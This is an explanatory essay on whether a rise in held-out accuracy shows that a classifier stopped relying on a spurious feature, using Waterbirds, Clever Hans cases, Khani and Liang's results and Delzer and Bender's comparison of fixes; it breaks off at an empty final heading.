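# Whether better held-out accuracy shows that a hidden flaw was removed

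## What a hidden flaw is and what held-out accuracy measures

A machine-learning classifier is a program that learns to sort inputs into categories from examples that people have labelled. It can learn to give right answers for a bad reason. For example, a classifier meant to tell ducks from sparrows may have learned mostly to tell lakes from woods, which works well as long as the ducks are on lakes. Developers who discover such a flaw usually change the training data, the training procedure or the model itself, then measure again how often the model is right on examples it did not see in training. They often treat a higher score as proof that the fix worked. How good that proof is depends on what the score measures and what it means for a flaw to be gone.

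*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. The dataset labels seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, puffins and mallards, as waterbirds and all other birds as landbirds. Each background shows either water (ocean or a lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set of 4,795 images, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Researchers still test fixes on these images, for instance in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026).

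The shape and plumage of the bird are core features, which are properties of the input that the task is about. The background is a spurious feature because it correlates with the right answer in the data but is not what the task is about. Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on the task and can't be determined from the pixels alone. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, points out that if the task were to classify by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one. The survey also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those created by data collection. Waterbirds do spend more time on water, but if only the waterbird pictures happened to carry a photographer's signature, that correlation would come from how someone collected the data. Papers use "shortcut", "confounder" and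 "Clever Hans feature" to mean roughly the same thing as "spurious feature".

A group is all the examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. Examples are aligned when the background predicts the correct label (landbirds on land and waterbirds on water) and conflicting when it predicts the wrong one (landbirds on water and waterbirds on land). The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 training images.

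Standard training minimises the average error on the training data, and the papers call it empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given *n* images *x* with labels *y*, the procedure searches for the model *f* that makes this quantity as small as it can:

(1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

Here ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The formula contains no term for the background, so a model isn't penalized for using it. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that standard training will therefore favour a spurious feature when it is strongly correlated with the label and easier to learn.

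### What the score estimates

Developers normally divide their labelled data at random into a training set, a validation set and a test set. They use the training set to adjust the model's weights and the validation set to choose between versions of the model, for example to decide how long to train. They keep the test set for a final score. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls the split between training and test data the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. Held-out accuracy is the share of correct answers on examples kept out of training.

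Testing on held-out images detects memorisation, because a model that had merely stored its training images would do badly on new ones. The split is random, so the test examples come from the same source, *P*, as the training examples, with the same mix of birds and backgrounds. Held-out accuracy therefore estimates the probability that the model is right on a new example drawn from *P*. This estimate can be quite precise. For a model with a true accuracy of 95%, a test set of 1,000 examples gives a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, provided nobody has used the test set to choose the model.

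*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a contract. A good held-out score supports a promise only about the model's aggregate performance, and only on future data from *P*.

Aggregate accuracy can hide errors on rare groups, as results on Waterbirds show. Unusually, its creators split backgrounds evenly in the validation and test sets so that the rare groups would contain enough images to measure. To report an average, they then weighted each group by its share of the training set, which gives roughly the result an ordinary random split would have shown. By that measure, a standardly trained network scored 97.3%, while a rule that used only the background would score 95%. The network therefore did not rely on the background alone, but the average does not show how heavily it relied on it.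 Its accuracy on the worst of the four groups, called worst-group accuracy, was only 60.0%. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after a single pass through the data, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to the zero that the background rule would score on images where the background conflicts with the bird. The two results differed by 3.5 points in average accuracy and by more than 50 points in worst-group accuracy.

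The restriction to *P* is harder to overcome, because it would remain even if every group scored well. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. Test images from the same source fit all three rules, so even unlimited test images could not show which rule the network had learned. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to that of random guessing, because it had learned to go by position.

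The most common name for this kind of flaw in the literature comes from Clever Hans, a horse exhibited in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to read numbers and do sums by tapping a hoof. Pfungst's *Clever Hans* reports that when the horse had to read numbers off cards, it was right 98% of the time if the questioner knew the answer and 8% of the time if nobody present did. The horse was responding to a tiny upward jerk of the head that questioners made unintentionally when the taps reached the right number. An audience could have watched a hundred more ordinary performances without learning this, because the cue was present in all of them.

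D'Amour and colleagues give some reason to think that such ambiguity isn't limited to toy problems, and that even with rich data the best-scoring model may not be the one with sound reasons. They retrained production-grade systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes a model's starting weights. The retrained models had nearly the same held-out performance but differed on stress tests, which probe a model with specially designed inputs. Selecting models by held-out score alone cannot distinguish between them, so which one a developer gets is partly luck.

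### Correlation, reliance and error

A claim about a flaw needs to distinguish correlation, reliance and error, which people often confuse. A correlation is a property of a dataset, such as a background that tends to appear with a particular label. Reliance is a property of a trained model: how much its output depends on a given feature when everything else is held fixed. An error is a wrong answer on a particular input. Correlation often leads to reliance, and reliance to errors, but a model can learn from correlated data without relying on the correlated feature, and it can rely on that feature without making an error.

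A network does not necessarily rely on a feature that correlates with the label. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) stacked pairs of small images one above the other. The lower image, a coat or a dress, was the core feature. The upper image was spurious but matched the label perfectly. In one version it was an aeroplane or a car, which is harder for the network to classify than the clothes, and in the other it was a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easier. To measure how much the network relied on the upper image, they blanked it out and tested the network on the clothes alone.

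| Upper image | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy with the upper image blanked out |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane or car (harder than the clothes) | 99.12% | 98.95% |
| Handwritten 0 or 1 (easier than the clothes) | 99.95% | 50.75% |

With vehicles on top, the network learned the clothes and almost entirely ignored the vehicles, though they predicted the label perfectly. With digits on top, it learned the digits and could only guess when they were blanked out. The blanking alone does not seem to explain this collapse, because the network trained with vehicles coped with it. The two models also had different held-out scores.

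The dominoes also bear on a disagreement about what counts as a spurious feature. Ye and colleagues count a feature as spurious only if it occurs with more than one label, as water does in Waterbirds. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* rejects this definition, arguing that even a perfect correlation can be spurious. The broader definition seems more useful here, because held-out data are least able to expose a feature that matches the label in every available example.

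Two models trained on the same data can also rely on different features. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) compared two classifiers trained on a collection of 9,963 photographs. Both had excellent test accuracy. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in a corner that nobody had noticed. The older type of classifier, based on Fisher vectors, relied on the tag. The neural network relied on the horse and rider, and cutting the tag out of a picture barely changed its decision.

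The tag-reading classifier also shows that a model can rely on the wrong cue without making errors. In photographs from the same collection, a tag in the corner did indicate a horse, so relying on it helped. The same classifier made mistakes once the researchers edited the images. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, its answer changed from "car" to "horse".

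In medicine, the errors can fall on the patients who most need a correct answer. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, by inserting a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray. Murali and colleagues trained a network to detect the condition and scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. The AUC was 0.94 when the sick patients had a drain and 0.74 when they did not, with the same healthy patients in both comparisons. Patients without a drain include those not yet treated. The gap does not by itself show that the network relied on the drains, because patients who needed one may have had larger collapses that are easier to see, which would also produce some gap. The researchers had separate evidence from heatmaps, which mark the image regions that influence the network most and showed its early layers responding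 to the drains.

### Removal and suppression

A hidden flaw is reliance on a spurious feature that the usual held-out score does not reveal. The idea also covers unwanted behaviours in language models that ordinary tests fail to reveal. Even careful people can miss such flaws. The neural network that ignored the source tags had a different flaw. Lapuschkin and colleagues had padded the edges of the photographs to make them square, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, so the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand without noticing this. They found it when they used a program to sort the heatmaps into clusters.

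Removing a flaw means that the model no longer relies on the feature, or no longer has the behaviour, under any relevant condition, whereas suppressing it means only that the reliance or behaviour does not show under the conditions tested. Suppose the developers of the tag-reading classifier cropped the corner with the tag off every test photograph. The model would no longer mistake a tagged car for a horse in their tests, but its weights would be unchanged, and it could make the same mistake on an uncropped photograph. Few people would mistake this for removal. Retraining is harder to judge because it does change the weights, and it is not obvious which dependencies have gone.

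*Complexity Matters* (2024) found, in experiments on artificial data, that the weights on a strongly correlated spurious feature could settle at significant values even after the model had confidently learned the core feature. Retraining on more balanced data reduced these weights. Leftover weights may do no harm while the core feature is clear, but they might matter when it is blurred or missing, and a clean test set may never contain such cases.

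A claim of removal is therefore a claim about how the model would behave if its inputs were different. Let *x* be an input and *x*′ a copy in which only the spurious feature has changed. For a classifier *f*, complete removal means that *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*′) for every such pair within the relevant range, whether or not either image appears in any dataset. A counterfactual test checks a sample of these pairs directly. For the bird classifier, the range would include a puffin in a bamboo forest and presumably one in a car park, although Waterbirds has no car parks. Someone has to choose the range, because a claim of removal that doesn't specify it is hard to test.

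In the terms of D'Amour and colleagues, this is a different contract from the one that held-out accuracy supports. A single pair on which the answer changes breaks this contract. Any number of correct answers on data from *P* may leave it untested, because that data may contain few or no pairs that could test it.

Developers often conclude that a hidden flaw is gone because held-out accuracy rose after a fix. The reasoning has an obvious appeal. Relying on a spurious feature causes errors, so a model that relies on it less should make fewer of them, and a model that makes fewer errors has presumably lost some of that reliance.

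## Why accuracy can rise while the flaw stays, or fall when it goes

That reasoning treats reliance as the only thing that could have changed the score. A simple model shows what else could have. Suppose a classifier can reach its answer by two routes. On a fraction *w* of inputs it follows the spurious feature, such as the background, and on the rest it follows the core feature, the bird. When it follows the core feature, it is right with probability *c*, which measures its skill at recognising birds. When it follows the spurious feature, it is right whenever that feature points to the correct label, which happens on a fraction *r* of the test examples. If the choice of route has nothing to do with which inputs are hard, the core route contributes (1 − *w*)*c* to the share of right answers and the spurious route contributes *wr*:

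accuracy = (1 − *w*)*c* + *wr*

This is a simplification, because trained networks usually blend features instead of switching between them. It still shows why a held-out score is hard to interpret, since that single number depends on three quantities. Developers who have labelled the backgrounds can count *r*, but the other two remain unknown.

Let *r* be 0.95, as in the Waterbirds training set, and start with *c* = 0.80 and *w* = 0.5. Accuracy is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95, or 87.5%. Suppose a change only improves how well the classifier recognizes birds, raising *c* to 0.95. Accuracy rises 7.5 points to 95%, although the classifier still follows the background as often as before. A change that removes the flaw by setting *w* to 0, but leaves *c* at 0.80, instead lowers accuracy 7.5 points to 80%.

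The reason is easier to see if the formula is rearranged as *c* + *w*(*r* − *c*). Reliance raises accuracy when *r* is larger than *c* and lowers it when *c* is larger, so removing the flaw raises accuracy only when *c* exceeds *r*. When the two are equal, *w* has no effect on accuracy, so the sharpened classifier would score 95% whether it followed the background always, half the time or never. A change that made the flaw worse could also reach 95% by raising *w* to 1 without improving core skill.

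In some datasets, higher accuracy is better evidence that the flaw was removed. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) describes a standard case in this research, where the core features determine the label perfectly, the spurious features predict it imperfectly, and the core features are harder to learn. There *c* can in principle reach 1 while *r* can't, so a skilled enough classifier would gain accuracy by ignoring the background. But *c* is the skill a classifier has actually acquired, and it may stay below *r* because the core features are harder to learn.

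In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues found signs of this trade-off outside toy models. They took ten networks trained to detect tumours in tissue slides and retrained the last layer of each with different random seeds and for different lengths of time. Among classifiers built on the same network, higher accuracy on slides from hospitals in the training data often went with lower accuracy on slides from a new hospital. They saw similar patterns in four of five further datasets. On Waterbirds, ordinary accuracy and worst-group accuracy peaked at different points in training.

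### What the inference needs

A rise in accuracy shows that a model relies less on a spurious feature only if the test data break the correlation between that feature and the label, the model's ability to use the relevant features has not changed, and the model has not started relying on another spurious feature instead. The test set must also be large enough that the rise is unlikely to be due to chance, and it must not have been used to choose the fix.

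Breaking the correlation means changing *r*. On a balanced test set with two labels, the background doesn't predict the right answer, so *r* is 0.5 and the formula gives a very different ranking.

| Classifier | *w* | *c* | Accuracy at *r* = 0.95 | Accuracy at *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any fix | 0.5 | 0.80 | 87.5% | 65% |
| Better core skill, same reliance | 0.5 | 0.95 | 95% | 72.5% |
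| Full reliance | 1 | 0.80 | 95% | 50% |
| No reliance | 0 | 0.80 | 80% | 80% |

On the balanced set, the true fix gains 15 points and scores highest. Test data from a new source may not show this advantage, because the correlation can hold there too. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* concludes that most leading benchmarks for testing models on new sources seem to lack the kind of shift that would expose reliance on such a correlation.

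The second row of the table shows why a balanced test set is not enough. Accuracy also rose by 7.5 points there, but because core skill improved, while reliance stayed the same. Many fixes could have this side effect, since adding images, training for longer or starting from a better network might all raise *c*. One way to separate a change in reliance from a change in core skill is to score the same classifier on both test sets and subtract. The core term cancels, leaving *w* times the difference in *r*. Before the fix, 87.5 − 65 is 22.5 points, and dividing by 45 gives *w* = 0.5. After the improvement in core skill, 95 − 72.5 is again 22.5 points, so *w* is still 0.5. This works only if the birds are equally easy to recognise in both sets.

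A balanced test set also covers only the feature that the developers balanced. Suppose the fix made the classifier rely on a photographer's signature instead of the background, and the signature agrees with the label on 97% of examples in both test sets. Accuracy would rise from 87.5% to 88.5% on the ordinary set and from 65% to 88.5% on the set balanced for backgrounds, but the classifier would still rely on the wrong feature half the time.

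Even a large test set may contain few conflicting examples. Among 1,000 ordinary test examples with *r* = 0.95, only about 50 are conflicting. The original classifier gets 40% of those right, with a standard error of about 7 points, so sampling error could easily hide a modest change in its reliance on the spurious feature. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) found that the same scarcity in validation sets makes it hard to choose between fixes.

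Choosing the fix by its test score causes two further problems. The first is luck. Suppose developers try twenty fixes that do nothing, each with a true accuracy of 87.5%. If the fixes' errors on 1,000 examples were independent, the best of the twenty would score about 89.5% by chance. In practice the errors would overlap, so the effect would be smaller. The second problem, unlike the first, doesn't shrink with more data. Where *r* exceeds *c*, classifiers with more reliance score higher, so picking the top score favours the flaw. Teney and colleagues warn that when accuracy on ordinary held-out data conflicts with accuracy on shifted data, studies that select models by the former will necessarily miss the models that do best on the latter.

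When the spurious feature really is uninformative, the link between reliance and error can be proved. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) does this for squared error. Let *h* be a model's prediction, *y* the right answer, and *h̄* the prediction averaged over the values of the spurious feature, with the core features held fixed. Then, writing E for an average over the data the model meets in use:

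E[(*h* − *y*)²] = E[(*h̄* − *y*)²] + E[(*h* − *h̄*)²]

The last term is the variation in the output that comes from the spurious feature. It can't be negative, so relying on that feature always adds error. The proof assumes that the spurious feature carries no information about the answer beyond what the core features give. It also compares a model with an averaged copy of itself, so the use of the core features stays fixed. Real fixes usually involve retraining, and a model retrained without one feature may use the others differently.

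### Losing accuracy by removing a useless feature

An explainer from the Stanford AI Lab gives two familiar reasons why removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy. The core features may not contain enough information to determine the answer, as when the object is blurred and the background helps identify it. The removal may also damage the core features, as when editing gender out of a sports photograph distorts the weights and the bar. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, showed that accuracy can fall even when neither reason applies.

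Khani and Liang studied overparameterised linear regression, in which the model has more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly. They assume that training produces the setting with the smallest sum of squared weights, because earlier work suggests that gradient descent, the usual training method, tends towards such solutions.

One of their examples has three core features and a single training example. The right answer is *y* = 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂ + 2*z*₃, and the spurious feature is *s* = *z*₁ + 2*z*₂ − 2*z*₃. The core features determine *s*, so it adds no information. In the training example, *z*₁ is 1 and the other two are 0, so *s* = 1 and *y* = 2. A model without *s* fits this by giving *z*₁ a weight of 2, so its sum of squared weights is 4. A model with *s* can give *z*₁ and *s* a weight of 1 each, which lowers the sum to 2. Training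 that minimizes this sum therefore uses *s*.

The training example contains no information about *z*₂ or *z*₃. The model without *s* gives both features a weight of zero. The model with *s* predicts *z*₁ + *s*, which equals 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂ − 2*z*₃. Its weight for *z*₂ is right by luck, and its weight for *z*₃ has the wrong sign.

| Test input (*z*₁, *z*₂, *z*₃) | Right answer | Prediction with *s* | Prediction without *s* |
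|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 2 | −2 | 0 |

Removing *s* therefore hurts on inputs where *z*₂ varies and helps where *z*₃ varies. The general rule follows in a few steps. Both models are exact along the directions that the training data cover, so only the uncovered parts of *y* and *s* matter; call them *y*ᵤ and *s*ᵤ. The model without *s* predicts zero for the uncovered part, and its squared error is *y*ᵤ². The model that gives *s* a weight *v* predicts *vs*ᵤ, and its squared error is (*y*ᵤ − *vs*ᵤ)². Subtracting the first from the second and averaging over the test data gives

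*v*² E[*s*ᵤ²] − 2*v* E[*s*ᵤ*y*ᵤ]

Removal raises the error whenever this quantity is negative, which happens when *s* and *y* have roughly the same relationship in the uncovered directions as in the covered ones.

Even when the dataset is balanced, removing a spurious feature can raise or lower accuracy. Balance constrains how the spurious feature *s* and the label *y* occur together, but the effect of removal also depends on the core features and on which of their directions the training data left out. Khani and Liang prove that for almost any list of spurious values and labels, including balanced ones, there are core features for which removal lowers the error on one test set and raises it on another. Their proof doesn't establish how common such cases are.

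Khani and Liang's experiments suggest that the effect also occurs in nonlinear models, though it was small. They trained a small neural network to tell whether a person was wearing lipstick, using 1,000 labelled photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The spurious feature was whether the person wore earrings, and they trained the network with and without this as an extra input. They repeated each run 50 times.

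| Group | Share of data | Accuracy with earrings input | Without it | Without it, after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |

Removing the input lowered overall accuracy by one point but raised accuracy on people who wore only earrings by almost 26 points. The first network relied heavily on the input. Its accuracy fell from 83.5% to 66.7% when Khani and Liang counted an answer as right only if it stayed right under both values of the earrings input. The second network had no such input, so by this measure its reliance was zero. But the photographs still showed the earrings, and the network might have learned to detect them from the pixels.

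In toxic-comment detection, the spurious features were 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Chinese", which Khani and Liang replaced with a neutral token. Overall accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. The largest difference in accuracy between identity terms shrank from 20.5 points to 1.8 among non-toxic comments, and from 70.1 to 28.4 among toxic ones. For comments containing "gay", accuracy rose by 19 points on non-toxic comments but fell by 40 on toxic ones.

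These models were small and had at most 1,000 labelled examples, and the mechanism depends on gaps in the training data. In a third experiment, on pairs of handwritten digits, the difference between the models with and without the spurious feature shrank as the training set grew. A large model trained on a lot of varied data might lose very little accuracy when the feature is removed.

A comparable trade-off appears in larger models, although its cause is less clear. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, with 11 billion and 7 billion parameters, on mixtures with different shares of examples containing spurious correlations. As that share grew, accuracy rose on kinds of spurious correlation absent from the fine-tuning data and fell on ordinary questions. The paper suggests that the models may have been using shortcuts to do well on the ordinary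 questions. However, mixtures with more spurious examples also had fewer ordinary ones, which could explain some of the fall.

To recover the lost accuracy, Khani and Liang use robust self-training. They first train a model that uses the spurious feature and have it label a large set of unlabelled examples. They then train a second model, which doesn't use that feature, on both the original and the new labels. In CelebA this recovered most of the lost percentage point and kept nearly all of the gain for people who wore only earrings.

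In the linear case, they prove that with enough varied unlabelled data, the second model makes exactly the same predictions as the first. In the three-feature example, the second model would learn the weights 2, 2 and −2 directly. Changing *s* alone would no longer affect its output, but it would keep the first model's mistake about *z*₃. The two models would be equally accurate on any data in which *s* follows from the core features as it did in training, even though only the first relies on *s*.

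### Whether a stable correlation does any harm

If a correlation will also hold wherever the model is used, there is a serious argument for letting the model keep relying on it. In the bird example, a classifier that stopped using the background would lose 7.5 points in use, just as it did in testing. But a higher score still doesn't show that the reliance was removed, because we would expect a model that still exploits a helpful correlation to score well.

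The best evidence for the objection comes from Nastl and Hardt's *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* On 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education, they compared models trained on every available feature with models trained only on features that plausibly cause the outcome. For diabetes, the causes included education and past smoking, while the full set also contained consequences of the disease, such as high blood pressure. In all 16 tasks, the models with every feature were more accurate, both on the populations they were trained on and on new ones.

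These results are weaker evidence against removal than they seem. A feature that doesn't cause the outcome isn't necessarily spurious. High blood pressure, for example, is a reasonable clue to diabetes. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps. They found that the relation to the outcome barely changed between populations for many of the non-causal features, but changed a lot for several supposedly causal ones. They then built artificial data in which they could control how these relationships changed. The model with every feature performed better when the non-causal relationships stayed the same, and the model with only the causal feature performed better when they reversed.

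Part of the disagreement is over the word "spurious". *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) observes that researchers often call a correlation spurious because it does not hold in other settings. Ye and colleagues say that spurious correlations tend to change as real-world data change. On that usage, a correlation that always held would not be spurious, but developers rarely know in advance that one will always hold.

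How far *r* would have to drop before removing the background improves accuracy depends on core skill. With *c* at 0.80, the background helps until *r* drops below 0.80, so a small shift would not be enough. Nastl and Hardt also found, in artificial data, that only a strong shift gave causal features the advantage. Such a shift can greatly reduce the accuracy of a model that still relies on the flaw. In a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), colour agreed with the label 98% of the time in training and only 2% of the time in the test. A model trained in the standard way scored nearly 99% on the training data and 14% on the test, while a predictor that used only shape stayed near 85% on both. Complete reversals are probably uncommon, so this result is closer to a worst case than to what we should expect.

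A classifier that relies on a correlation can harm the people the correlation doesn't fit, even if the correlation is perfectly stable. In the bird example, the original classifier gets 90% of aligned examples and 40% of conflicting ones right. Removing the flaw brings both to 80% but lowers average accuracy by 7.5 points. Whether that drop is acceptable depends on who is in the smaller group. For the pneumothorax detector, that group would include the patients whom doctors have not yet treated.

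Developers also don't always know which groups to check. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared a large collection of chest X-ray models on images from a new source. Overall, models that did better on familiar data also did better on the new images, with a correlation of 0.86. Within a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 new images, the correlation was −0.60. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs. The subset's existence is less surprising because the researchers had searched for one with this property. But they checked the result on models they had kept out of the search, and randomly chosen subsets still showed a strong positive correlation.

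For some tasks, the reason for a decision matters regardless of accuracy. According to the Stanford AI Lab explainer, "some people are Muslim" and "some people are Christian" should get the same toxicity score. That would remain true even if comments mentioning one religion were reliably toxic more often, because a different score would penalise the writer of a harmless comment for what other people wrote. Accuracy can also be a poor guide here because the test labels may share the flaw. Khani and Liang found that human raters had marked the phrase "username is gay" as toxic. A model that ignored the identity term and called the phrase harmless would lose accuracy.

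## Test data in which the spurious feature still predicts the answer

An ordinary random split copies any spurious correlation in the training data into the test set, so a model that relies entirely on the spurious feature can still score well.

Delzer and Bender measured how much a held-out split can hide when the spurious feature still predicts the label. They built most of their datasets from 1,000 images, 800 for training and 200 for validation. In the versions they call symmetric, the spurious feature pointed to the right label in 98% of the images of each class. This left each class with only eight training images and two validation images in which the feature pointed to the wrong label. The test sets were separate and much larger, and for three of the datasets they were balanced, with at least 400 images in every group.

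Their simplest dataset, Squares, contains artificial images of a small red square. The task is to tell dark squares from bright ones, and the spurious feature is the brightness of the background. In CelebA Smiling, the task is to recognise a smile, and the researchers added a watermark that was usually bolder on smiling faces. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue with and without breast cancer metastases, and its spurious feature is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals. For each dataset, they trained ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, and kept the version with the highest validation accuracy.

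| Dataset (symmetric version) | Validation accuracy | Accuracy on the balanced test | Worst-group accuracy on the balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 97.5% | 51.1% | 1.8% |
| CelebA Smiling | 94.0% | 51.3% | 7.3% |
| Camelyon17 | 99.0% | 55.3% | 9.2% |

A rule that used only background brightness would score 98% on the Squares validation set and 50% on the balanced test, so the network behaved almost exactly like that rule. Dividing the gap between the network's two scores by the difference in *r*, as in the previous section, gives a reliance of about 0.97. Four of the 200 validation images were conflicting, so getting all four wrong would lower validation accuracy by only two points.

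Training accuracy did not reveal the problem either. On Squares and Camelyon17, the networks got every training image right, including the conflicting ones. Delzer and Bender attribute this to overfitting. With so few conflicting images, a network can memorise them and use the spurious feature for the rest.

These conditions are deliberately harsh, and a weaker correlation hides less of the flaw. The fifth dataset, Follicles, has 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, which the researchers used unaltered. The task is to tell early follicles from growing ones. Growing follicles are usually larger, so a rule based on size alone would be right on 82% of the images, but size is not a valid criterion. With an ordinary split into 80% training, 10% validation and 10% test data, the network's accuracy was 89.3% on the validation set and 84.5% on the test set, but 48.1% on the group of test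 images where it did worst.

### Choosing a fix with two conflicting images per group

Delzer and Bender then applied five fixes to the same flawed networks:

- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group.
- Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, retrains the whole network and gives more weight to groups on which its loss has been high.
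- P-ClArC estimates which direction in the network's internal activations corresponds to the spurious feature, then projects that direction out.
- RR-ClArC estimates the same direction and retrains the network with a penalty for being sensitive to it.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters images until the network changes its answer. A teacher checks whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered image joins the training set with its original label.

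The main measure was average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the four groups. On a balanced test set it equals ordinary accuracy. In the asymmetric versions of the datasets, only one of the two classes has the 98% correlation. CelebA Blond is a hair-colour task in which gender is the spurious feature. The table lists the fixes from highest to lowest average result.

| Dataset | Before | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
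|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
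| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

CFKD did best on six of the nine datasets, but it had help that developers may not have. Its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a second network trained on balanced data. The other four methods received correct group labels instead. DFR was at a disadvantage because it retrained on images the network had already seen, usually only 32 of them. In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, which left almost no error to learn from. On Follicles, DFR had 372 images, of which the network initially classified 81.6% correctly, and it raised average group accuracy by ten points.

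Average and worst-group accuracy usually rose together, but not always. The last row of the next table comes from a second round of experiments, in which the researchers guessed the group labels by clustering heatmaps.

| Fix and dataset | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DFR, Blond, symmetric | 72.7 → 73.1 | 38.2 → 35.8 |
| Group DRO, Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 → 56.3 | 7.3 → 4.8 |
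| CFKD, Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 → 75.4 | 42.1 → 36.2 |
| P-ClArC, Camelyon17, asymmetric, guessed labels | 75.4 → 76.5 | 42.1 → 32.2 |

The DFR result could easily be noise, since the drop is about four images in a group of 165. The Camelyon17 results are less likely to be noise, because each group in that test set has 1,700 images. With guessed labels, Group DRO and RR-ClArC also raised average accuracy on that dataset while lowering worst-group accuracy. So even on a balanced test set, overall accuracy can rise while accuracy for one group falls.

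Developers also must choose settings for each fix, such as which layer to modify and how long to retrain. Delzer and Bender mostly chose them by average group accuracy on the validation set. Each conflicting group there had two images, so its accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single image moved the average over the four groups by 12.5 points. A classifier that is right on 40% of a group's images has a 16% chance of getting both validation images right, and one that is right on 90% has a 19% chance of getting at least one wrong. A developer who tries many settings will therefore probably find some poor classifiers with perfect scores and may discard good ones.

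This seems to have happened in the study. On asymmetric CelebA Blond, P-ClArC had its highest validation score when applied at layer 1 but its highest test score at layer 6. On symmetric CelebA Smiling with guessed labels, the RR-ClArC network with the best validation score reached only 57.0% on the test set. Another network among the top 20 would have done about as well as the one chosen with correct labels, which reached 68.7%. Delzer and Bender suspect that Group DRO gave steadier results partly because it has fewer settings to tune, and so fewer chances of a lucky score.

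The test sets were also balanced only for the features the researchers had chosen. In their Camelyon17 sample, a black bar covered part of some images, and by chance all of those images showed healthy tissue. In CelebA Blond, the background colour seems to have correlated with hair colour. The researchers had no labels for these features, so they could not measure whether any fix changed the networks' reliance on them.

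### Why data from a new place may not help

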